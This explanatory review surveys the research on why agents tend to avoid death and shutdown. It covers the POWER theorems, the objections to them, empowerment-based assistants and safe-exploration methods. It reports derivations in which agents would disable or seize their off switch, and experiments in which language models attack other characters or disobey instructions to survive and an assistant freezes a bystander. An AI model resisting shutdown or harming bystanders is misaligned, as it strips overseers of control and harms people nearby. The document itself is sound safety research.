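An agent can avoid death even if its objective has nothing to do with options, surprise or its own body. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has to keep working until it has fetched it. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that survival is similarly useful for most goals. Bostrom called an aim convergent if achieving it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is the clearest candidate, and others include acquiring resources, gathering information and keeping one's goals from being changed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many of these aims are forms of power, since staying alive, for example, leaves an agent with at least some ability to pursue its goals.

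### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They start with a decision process that has no rewards and work out what the best policy would be for many different ways of attaching rewards to its states. The POWER of a state s is the average, over these reward functions R, of what the best policy could earn from there:

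POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the return of the best policy for R, starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with four exits and can't return once it leaves. Three exits lead to loops where it can stay alive forever, and the fourth leads to death. Each of these four outcomes has a reward per step drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is close to 1. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have it, so death is the best choice a quarter of the time. The highest of the four draws averages 4/5, which is the POWER of the fork. Most of the earlier programs fixed the reward for death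 at zero, but here it is drawn like the others and averages 1/2, which is a dead agent's POWER.

The argument doesn't depend on drawing rewards uniformly. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 can be assigned to death and the three living loops in 24 ways. Six of these give the 0.9 to death, and 18 give it to a living loop. Any four different rewards produce the same ratio.

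Their main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
2. The agent's other worthwhile patterns share no states with D or D′.

Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffles make a pattern in D best as make a pattern in D′ best. At the fork, D′ contains only death and D contains the three loops. If death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the first loop's makes that loop best. Each shuffle that makes death best can therefore be paired with one that makes the first loop best. The same swap works with the other two loops, which gives the ratio of three to one.

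The theorem first assumes a symmetry, which irregular chance events can break. It also assumes a long horizon. Suppose the fork has only two exits, one to death and one to a hallway that leads to the three loops. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares death with the hallway, and death has the higher reward half the time. Turner and colleagues prove a version for every discount factor, but it requires stricter symmetries. They also give an example in which moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions, because a few goals that benefit greatly can raise the average.

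### Pac-Man without a score

In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the score doesn't count, and a caught player stays forever on a screen showing the final positions. In the situation they examine, a ghost kills the player immediately if the player goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Avoiding left is therefore best under most reward functions, although few of these functions resemble the original score.

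This explains why the player avoids a ghost in the next square, but it doesn't show that the player would try to win a long chase. In the seven-cell corridor, the pursuer always catches the prey by the sixth step. The prey then stays dead whatever its policy, so every policy earns the same average reward, and the theorem doesn't imply that the prey would run. With a discount factor below 1, rewards collected before capture would also count. Running might then help or hurt, depending on which cells have the high rewards.

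The fork also shows how this route to survival differs from empowerment.

| Situation | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| At a fork with no exit to death | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| Settled in a living loop | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Dead | 1/2 | 0 bits |

Like empowerment, POWER counts the ability to die in an agent's favour and doesn't distinguish death from a life without choices. But an empowered agent maximises the number in the last column, so it would stay at the fork forever if it could. The agents in Turner and colleagues' argument maximise their own rewards instead of POWER, and each gives up its POWER as soon as it takes its best exit. For one agent in four, that exit is death, and taking it isn't a mistake. Predicting what a particular agent will do therefore requires knowing something about how it got its goal.

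### Goals that come from training

Real agents rarely follow the best possible policy, and their goals come from training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address the first problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider many ways of making decisions, including random choice and learning from experience, and find the same tendency in those that are retargetable. Roughly, a decision process is retargetable if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one choice to another. If many rearrangements redirect it from dying to surviving, most settings lead it to survive.

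Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider which goals an agent could learn from training. Training can't determine an agent's goal in situations it has never met. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end behave identically until someone moves the coin. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

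The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states ahead appeared in training, so shuffling their rewards doesn't change how compatible the goal is with the training. If there are n suitable states that the agent can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With the three living loops, that is at least three quarters.

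The true share can be much higher, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model. At γ = 0.99, staying in a loop forever is worth 100 times the loop's reward. Shutdown at the fork would then be best only if its reward were more than 100 times the highest of the three loop rewards, which happens for about one reward function in four million. But the proof assumes that no reward is negative. If rewards were spread evenly between −1 and 1, all three loops would have negative rewards one time in eight, and shutdown would then nearly always be best.

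Krakovna and Kramar didn't train an agent to test the result, and they list the random choice of goal among the assumptions that need further study. That assumption is probably the weakest. A learning algorithm may be more likely to produce simple goals, or goals that treat new situations like familiar ones, and the proof would then be a poor guide to how often shutdown avoidance occurs.

### Disputes about the counting

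Some philosophers doubt that counting goals reveals much about what agents will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. He finds that Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, but also to prefer choices that leave less to chance. In a comment on a draft, Gallow explained that these tendencies make it hard to predict whether she will keep her options open. She has a reason to take an early action that leads to more choices, because it belongs to more of her possible plans, but also a reason to avoid it, because it makes her future less predictable. He didn't know which effect would be stronger. The second could even favour death, since death leaves very little to chance.

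Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money helps with most goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from seizing control of humanity. This is a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about self-preservation.

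His other objections also apply to that claim. In one, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large sealed network of harmless states where the agent can, for example, count sheep. Suppose the exit to death at the fork leads instead to nine dream states, and the agent can stay in any of them. There are now twelve places to settle, so the best one is in Dreamland three times out of four. The counting argument for survival now implies that most agents would withdraw from the world permanently.

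The ratio depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, much as an occupancy agent's score depends on how many buttons its designer lists. A sensible agent would arguably value all nine dream states about equally. If they share one reward, Dreamland is best only one time in four, as death was. But the agent might also value the three living loops equally, and death would then be best half the time.

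*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also questions whether the shuffles are relevant to real agents. A decent person values helping an old woman across the street above robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most shuffles of those values would put a crime first, but the person isn't decent by luck, because their upbringing didn't shuffle the values. Thorstad thinks the same could hold for an intelligent machine that learns from reasonably good data. Turner and colleagues had already accepted that designers try to choose good rewards, but warned that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar's proof answers part of the objection by keeping only goals that fit the training, but it still picks among those at random. Settling the question requires evidence about which goals training produces.

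Tarsney defends a more modest version of convergence. He describes an agent's goal by how much it values each final outcome, and its power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. A dead agent can only do nothing, so it can bring about only one lottery. A living agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can bring about others as well. If its goal is chosen at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, it is therefore more likely to choose life than death.

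Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will have coffee this morning if a robot is destroyed, while a working robot can set the chance anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. By surviving, a robot that wants the person to have coffee can raise the chance by 60 percentage points, and one that wants to prevent it can lower the chance by 20. Only a robot that doesn't care whether the person has coffee gains nothing. Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any goal would prefer to have extra lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) when they extend the old ones in every direction, as they do here. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk or loss to get them.

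This version seems to avoid the Dreamland problem if the agent's goal concerns something in the outside world, such as coffee, because its many ways of counting sheep don't affect that goal. But the argument assumes that a living agent could reproduce the results of its own death, which may not hold if others react to its being alive. Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney tried a looser definition that lets outcomes change places, as in Turner and colleagues' shuffles, and found that agents were no longer always strictly more likely to choose the more powerful option. He concludes that convergence is real but may often predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

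### The off switch

A switched-off machine can't act, so being off is an absorbing state unless someone turns it back on. Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

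An agent that maximises its own options has a more direct reason to interfere with the switch. Suppose it can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If a person switches it off one time in four whatever it does, its empowerment falls to 2.25 bits, and disabling the switch would restore it to 3. If only the agent could operate the switch, being off would count as a ninth outcome, and its empowerment would rise to 3.17 bits. It would therefore gain more by taking control of the switch than by destroying it. An occupancy agent would also try to stay on, for the same reason that it avoids death.

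As with death, either agent would have an incentive to prevent being switched off only if it could foresee it, and a prompt restart would weaken that incentive. This conclusion follows from the agents' objectives but has not been tested directly, because none of the empowered or occupancy agents in the earlier experiments had an off switch to disable.

### Maximising people's options

A designer could reward a machine for increasing a person's options instead of its own. Guckelsberger and colleagues' game companion did this in part by giving some weight to the player's empowerment. The method appeals to designers of assistants because the machine doesn't have to infer what the person wants. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) used approximations of the person's empowerment as the assistant's objective. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure, the number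 of choices open to the other agent.

The change of objective makes the off switch safer, but not completely safe. Suppose a person can bring about 4 outcomes alone and 16 others with the assistant's help. While the switch works, the person can reach all 20, which is 4.32 bits of empowerment. Disabling it would leave 16, or 4 bits, so the assistant has a reason to leave it alone. But if the person switches the assistant off, only 4 outcomes remain, or 2 bits. An assistant that maximises the empowerment it expects the person to have after deciding whether to press the switch would disable it, to protect the person from that loss, if it thought the chance of a press was above about 14 per cent.

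Helping one person can also harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, which moved whenever they reached it. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They measured effective empowerment, which doesn't involve searching for the most informative way to act.

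They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. For each kind of assistant, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
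| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes harmed the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal, while one that could freeze people stopped the bystander from moving near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal learnt to freeze the bystander because the bystander got in the way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have given an assistant pursuing empowerment less reason to intervene. Empowerment was the safer of the two objectives for bystanders when the assistant had the most influence, but it still harmed them in about a quarter of the layouts.

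These figures compare the trained assistant with a random one, which affects how serious they are. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant never moved the box, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user, whereas a random assistant might move it by accident. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission, but the bystander may have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages also count any fall in empowerment, so they measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much.

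The researchers also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals as a result. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, so the designer must still decide whose options count and by how much. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

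### Language models that can starve

Language models can also behave as if they want to survive, but this isn't good evidence for any of these mechanisms. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models from 2024 and 2025 control characters that use up energy, can share it or kill for it, and die when it runs out. With two starving characters and no food, GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while five of the eight models never attacked. When told to fetch a treasure, GPT-4o obeyed in 100 per cent of trials if the route was safe, but in 33 per cent if the only route led through deadly poison. Three models always obeyed. These rates are all close to multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each. The instructions never told the models to survive, but they described dying, killing and poison in words that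 people use when their lives are at stake. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent, although it changed neither the available actions nor their consequences. An agent calculating its empowerment or its future range of actions from the game's rules would have had no reason to respond to that sentence. A better test would keep the wording fixed and change how death affects the character's later options.

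## What option preservation offers safe exploration

Safe exploration means learning about an environment without causing irreversible harm. Objectives that preserve options look well suited to it because they discourage actions that would end or restrict an agent's future, without anyone having to list the dangers. However, the agents that learnt to survive from experience, such as the players in Crafter and the four-legged occupancy robot, could die and restart repeatedly in simulation. Their skill shows that training can produce a fairly safe policy, but it isn't evidence that agents can explore safely while they learn.

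A test of safe learning has to count failures from the first step, because a test of the final policy misses those that happen during training. If an agent dies in each of its first 10,000 episodes but never afterward, its final policy is perfect, but a designer with one real helicopter would have lost it in the first episode. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it down again, and stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. Most exploration algorithms include no such precautions because they assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false when there is an absorbing state.

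### When an agent refuses a risk

Suppose an agent can act safely and continue with a future worth V, or take a risk that brings an extra reward g now but kills it with probability p. Dying costs a penalty P on the next step. The safe action is worth γV and the risky one g + γ[(1 − p)V − pP]. The agent refuses the risk if the first is larger, which means

P > g/(pγ) − V.

For g = 10, p = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and V = 100, the penalty must exceed 910. Without a penalty, the agent would refuse a 1 per cent chance of death only if the gain were less than about one point.

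An option bonus can replace the penalty. Suppose the agent earns w points per bit of empowerment at each step, and expects to have 2 bits for as long as it lives. Its future options are worth 2w/(1 − γ), or 200w. If it dies, it loses 200w points on top of V, just as it would with a penalty of 200w. For 200w to reach 910 points, w must be about 4.6.

For any fixed weight, the agent will still accept some gambles. At a weight of 4.6, it accepts a 1 per cent chance of death for 11 points, or a 0.9 per cent chance for 10. If the agent were offered the second gamble at every step, it would accept every time and have only a 40 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps. A fixed penalty has the same weakness.

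Unlike a fixed penalty for death, the bonus also discourages an agent from falling into a pit that leaves it alive but unable to move. But the bonus weakens as the agent's options shrink. An agent that expects only half a bit per step has 230 points of options to lose, so it would accept the original gamble. Taking more risks when options are few might suit a starving mouse, but not a damaged robot on a ledge.

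A large bonus can also stop an agent from finishing its task. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent loses its future options just as it would by dying. At a weight of 4.6 and 2 bits per step, the agent gives up 920 points by finishing, so it will put off finishing unless the reward for reaching the goal is larger.

### Combining options with a task

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, give an agent the reward

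αR(s, a) + β log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)],

where R is the task reward, α and β are weights, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that the agent took action a, judged from the outcome. If the outcome always identifies the action, p is 1 and the bonus becomes −β log π(a | s), which is the maximum occupancy reward. Unlike an occupancy agent, however, this one earns nothing by pressing useless buttons after death, because the outcome reveals nothing and p equals π. The agent adds up control over single steps, which isn't the same as empowerment over a whole sequence, but in a grid world the total was still highest in open areas and lowest near corners and dead ends.

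Leibfried and colleagues tested two versions on simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One trained directly on the combined reward, and the other added a separately learnt empowerment bonus to the reward for soft actor-critic. The first learnt faster early on with a four-legged robot, and the second helped with Hopper and a humanoid, but neither consistently beat ordinary soft actor-critic. The researchers note that reward and empowerment can conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states with few options. They measured reward but not falls, and their main graphs show the best average score so far, which can't drop if a robot starts falling again. A second set of graphs shows the unadjusted scores.

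Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, set a minimum for the task instead of adding the two rewards. Their agent measures its options using only those ways of choosing action sequences that achieve a required task value on average:

maximise I(Aʰ; S_{t+h} | s), subject to E[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄,

where h is the horizon, Q is the value of a sequence for the task and Q̄ is the minimum. They calculate this with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, adding a term μQ that gives more weight to sequences that are good for the task. At μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and a very large μ gives the best policy for the task alone. In one small grid, where each step cost a point, agents had 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment on average with no task requirement. As the requirement became stricter, this fell towards zero.

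In another grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, and every other route was much longer. At μ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one square further on, and at 0.17 it went through the tunnel and reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe the stopping as caution, which is reasonable if the goal may change. But the tunnel contained no danger, so an agent that only had to reach the goal would have failed and gained nothing by stopping.

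They also tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal moves unexpectedly. In 10,000 simulations for each of several move times, the empowered agent did no worse than an agent that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This comparison counted only the steps after the goal moved, so it left out the time the empowered agent had lost by taking a longer route. The agents planned with a complete model and did no learning. The method's minimum also applied to task performance, whereas safe exploration needs a minimum level of safety.

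Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use a drone's options directly as a safety signal. From the drone's current position and velocity, a simulator runs a sample of possible flights over a fixed time. The program estimates λ, the volume of space the drone could reach without a collision, and uses the reward

r = (reward for being near the target) × log(cλ).

The designer chooses c, and a smaller value makes the drone more cautious. Flights that end in a collision add nothing to λ. The score also depends on how the drone is moving, since a drone flying fast towards a wall can reach less free space than one hovering in the same place.

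The researchers tested trained drones on 100 maps with gaps of different widths. The drone with the ordinary reward succeeded on 82 per cent. Drones with the new reward succeeded on 89 per cent at c = 10, 92 per cent at c = 1 and 99 per cent at c = 0.5. The safest drone took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 for the ordinary drone, but spent 86 per cent less time within ten centimetres of a wall.

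This is some of the most direct evidence that an option-based reward can reduce accidents, but Daubt and Redder counted collisions only for the final policy, not during training. They apparently trained one drone per setting and acknowledge running no significance tests, so luck in training might explain part of the difference. The ordinary drone lost future reward when it crashed but received no explicit penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that counting options works better than penalising collisions. The sign problem could also return, because log(cλ) is negative when λ is below 1/c, and crashing would then stop the negative rewards.

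### How large a penalty must be

Defining failure as leaving the last safe state is often more useful than defining it as the crash itself. Once a pole passes its critical angle, no push can keep it from falling, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In the seven-cell corridor this set is empty, because the pursuer always wins. If the prey had a refuge that the pursuer couldn't enter, the kernel would include the refuge and every position from which the prey could reach it in time.

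They prove that a finite penalty can make the best policy perfectly safe starting from any state in the kernel, if nothing happens by chance and every state outside the kernel leads to failure within some maximum time. A larger penalty does no harm in theory, because an agent that stays in the kernel never incurs it. This is consistent with the earlier result about gambles, because without chance an agent that leaves the kernel is certain to fail, so it can't trade a small risk for a small gain.

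The longer an agent takes to fail after leaving the kernel, the larger the penalty has to be. If failure comes T steps later, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ, so the designer has to divide it by γᵀ to compensate. For a delay of 100 steps, the penalty has to be 2.7 times as large at γ = 0.99, but more than 37,000 times as large at γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

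The penalty needed for safety also depends on the task reward. In one example, a satellite can fire a thruster to move closer to a planet or further away. If it earns a reward only for resting at the right distance, any penalty above zero is enough to make it safe. But if it earns the same reward anywhere near that distance, whatever its speed, the penalty must be 111 times the reward per step, because the satellite could otherwise collect reward while drifting towards a crash.

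A penalty works less well if the designer is willing to accept some risk. Suppose an agent earns nothing by staying where it is and one point by entering a failure state, and the designer wants it to enter 10 per cent of the time. The agent always enters if the penalty is below a critical value and never enters if it is above. At exactly the critical value, any frequency is equally good for the agent, so no penalty reliably produces the 10 per cent. The proof of perfect safety also doesn't cover randomness, and Massiani and colleagues say that it concerns the best policy, not how to learn it safely.

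*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for varied actions to the task reward and the failure penalty. If an agent must act safely, the entropy of its next action can't exceed the logarithm of the number of safe actions. An agent in the open with four safe moves can reach an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while one beside a cliff with three safe moves can reach only ln 3, or 1.10. The bonus therefore pushes the agent away from the edge, and a larger bonus makes it keep a greater distance and take longer to reach its target. The paper reports that this also protects the agent against random errors in its movements, even when the errors are larger than in training.

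As under the maximum occupancy principle, the best policy sometimes takes a fatal action, and the paper proves that no finite penalty prevents this entirely. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is the same as if fatal actions were unavailable. A designer can therefore train the agent with the bonus and afterwards let it take only its most probable action. This makes the final policy safer but doesn't protect the agent while it is still learning by choosing actions at random.

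### Limits on what an agent may try

To protect an agent while it learns, a designer can forbid it from exploring in ways that are too risky, however large the reward. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent can get home. If someone recalls it at a random moment T, there must be a return policy that brings it back to its starting state with probability at least δ:

E[P(the agent gets home from S_T)] ≥ δ.

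The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. With δ at 0.99, a mouse that makes a hundred trips could have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, so the designer has to choose δ with the whole learning period in mind.

A list of safe places isn't enough to meet this requirement, because whether a place is safe enough depends on how often the agent plans to cross it. If a patch of ice breaks one time in ten, an agent that crosses it and comes back has an 81 per cent chance of getting home, which is acceptable if δ is 0.8. A second round trip lowers the chance to 66 per cent, which is too low.

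The agent also has to account for its own ignorance. Suppose the only door home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. An agent that averages the two possibilities treats the door as one that opens half the time and concludes that it will get through if it keeps trying, but it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for ever. An agent makes a similar mistake if it takes an irreversible step on the grounds that every possible world has some route home. The right route may differ between worlds, so the step isn't safe if the agent doesn't know which world it is in and a wrong turn is fatal.

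Finding out whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently:

1. Find the best way home from every state, deducting something for each step whose result is uncertain.
2. Find the most informative exploration plan that keeps the estimated chance of getting home above δ.
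3. Take one step, update the beliefs about the world and repeat.

The agent may miss places it could have explored safely, but it stays within the chosen level of risk if its initial beliefs are sound. Those beliefs must also let it learn about a place before going there, for example by judging a slope from the ground nearby.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests a method that checks for both safe ground and a way back, using a simulated rover on a map of Martian terrain. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places are similar, predicts the ground ahead and how uncertain the prediction is. The rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that moved at random eventually tried an unsafe move. The method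 also needs the terrain to be as smooth as the model assumes.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to continuous movement. Their program draws several models of how the robot might move and allows only behaviour that meets the safety constraints in all of them. Averaging the models would be less cautious, because a few that predict safe movement could outweigh one that predicts a crash. They prove that, under certain conditions, the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

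Other methods try to learn which steps an agent can't take back. According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), an earlier method judged this from the order in which events usually happen. For instance, a vase is whole before it is broken, never after. The method looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, used the same threshold everywhere and gave the agent no way to recover from a mistake. *Learning to Undo* instead estimates reversibility from the agent's own experience and adds a rollback operation. Rollback helps only if the earlier state can be restored, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible after a real helicopter crashes.

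Reversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. A mouse that avoided everything irreversible would never eat, because it can't restore the food it eats. In a chase, hardly any move is reversible, since the prey can step back to its old square but can't return the pursuer to where it was.

In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a human supplies the missing information. An agent that has entered an irreversible state asks the human to reset it, and the human also identifies the step at which it entered that state. Once the agent is in an irreversible state it stays in one, so the human can find this step by repeatedly halving the recording, which takes about ten checks for a thousand steps. The agent then learns as if each irreversible step earned slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward, which makes staying in irreversible states worse than staying in reversible ones. The agent still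 learns by entering irreversible states, so the method suits a robot that gets stuck under a table better than one that falls off a cliff.

All these methods depend on knowledge that someone supplies or that the agent gains from earlier failures.

| Method | What it must have in advance | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home with probability δ | Sound beliefs about how the world might work | Learning |
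| Terrain model | A safe place to start and reasonably smooth ground | Learning |
| Constraints across sampled models | Models that include something close to the truth | Learning |
| Reversibility estimates | Experience of steps the agent couldn't undo | Learning, after some mistakes |
| Human resets | Someone who can rescue the agent and recognise the mistake | Learning, after some mistakes |
| Large failure penalty | The failure states, and limits on rewards and on the time to failure | The final policy |
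| Free space within reach | A simulator that recognises collisions | The final policy |

### Choices for the designer

A designer who wants to use options as a safety signal first has to decide which variables count. Daubt and Redder count the places the drone can go, which a crash would prevent it from reaching. They use its velocity to calculate those places, but don't count different velocities as outcomes. The same division would suit other machines. For a warehouse robot, the designer could count the shelves it can reach, and use its battery level and motor temperature only to predict which shelves those are. Counting battery level and motor temperature as outcomes would reward the robot for being able to overheat, the same problem that led Ji and colleagues to leave out health.

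The horizon should be long enough to include a danger while the agent can still avoid it. Daubt and Redder set it to the time the drone needs to stop from its maximum speed. Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall 0.9 metres away at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs one second and one metre to stop. A half-second horizon would count braking as safe, because the drone would travel only 0.75 metres in that time. If the horizon is too long, however, every sampled flight may end in a collision, much as every six-step sequence in the corridor ended in capture.

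The time an agent takes to stop doesn't tell a designer how far ahead it must look to avoid starving or being caught by a pursuer. A robot may need a horizon of one second to avoid walls and an hour to manage its battery, and a single horizon can't serve both well. The designer could calculate a short-horizon score for collisions and add a separate rule that the robot must always be able to reach its charger, much like Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent always be able to get home.

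The model of danger could come from a simulator, a person or recordings of earlier behaviour. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recordings and uses it as a bonus when an agent starts to explore. The bonus sped up learning on several tasks, including moving a cube and navigating a maze. An estimate made in advance could in principle help an agent recognise danger before its first mistake, though faster learning isn't evidence of safety. The estimate would also have to be good. Of four other methods tested on such data, one gave nearly every state the maximum score and another produced practically unbounded values. With either, an agent might be unable to tell a ledge from an open field. Nor could an agent learn from recordings about a danger that never appears in them.

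How an agent scores unfamiliar actions matters as much as how it models familiar ones. Jung and colleagues' pendulum program gave unfamiliar actions the maximum score. A cautious agent could instead calculate its empowerment under several plausible models and use the lowest result. It would then treat an unknown drop as a loss of options until it had evidence that the drop was harmless. It would also explore more slowly and might never try something useful that looked dangerous. None of the empowered agents in the earlier experiments worked this way, so the benefits remain untested.

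Finally, the designer has to decide whose options count. A drone that protects only its own room to manoeuvre treats a pedestrian as an obstacle, and a bonus for its own options gives it a reason to keep people away from its off switch. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that a game companion could pursue any task while increasing the player's empowerment. Reversing their method of setting a minimum could help here, by having the machine pursue its task only in ways that leave each person with, say, at least 2 bits of empowerment. A machine that maximised the sum of people's options instead could take 2 bits from one person to give 3 to another. A minimum would rule that out, but someone might start below it, like the bystander trapped behind a box in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The designer would then have to decide whether the machine must free that person before doing anything else.
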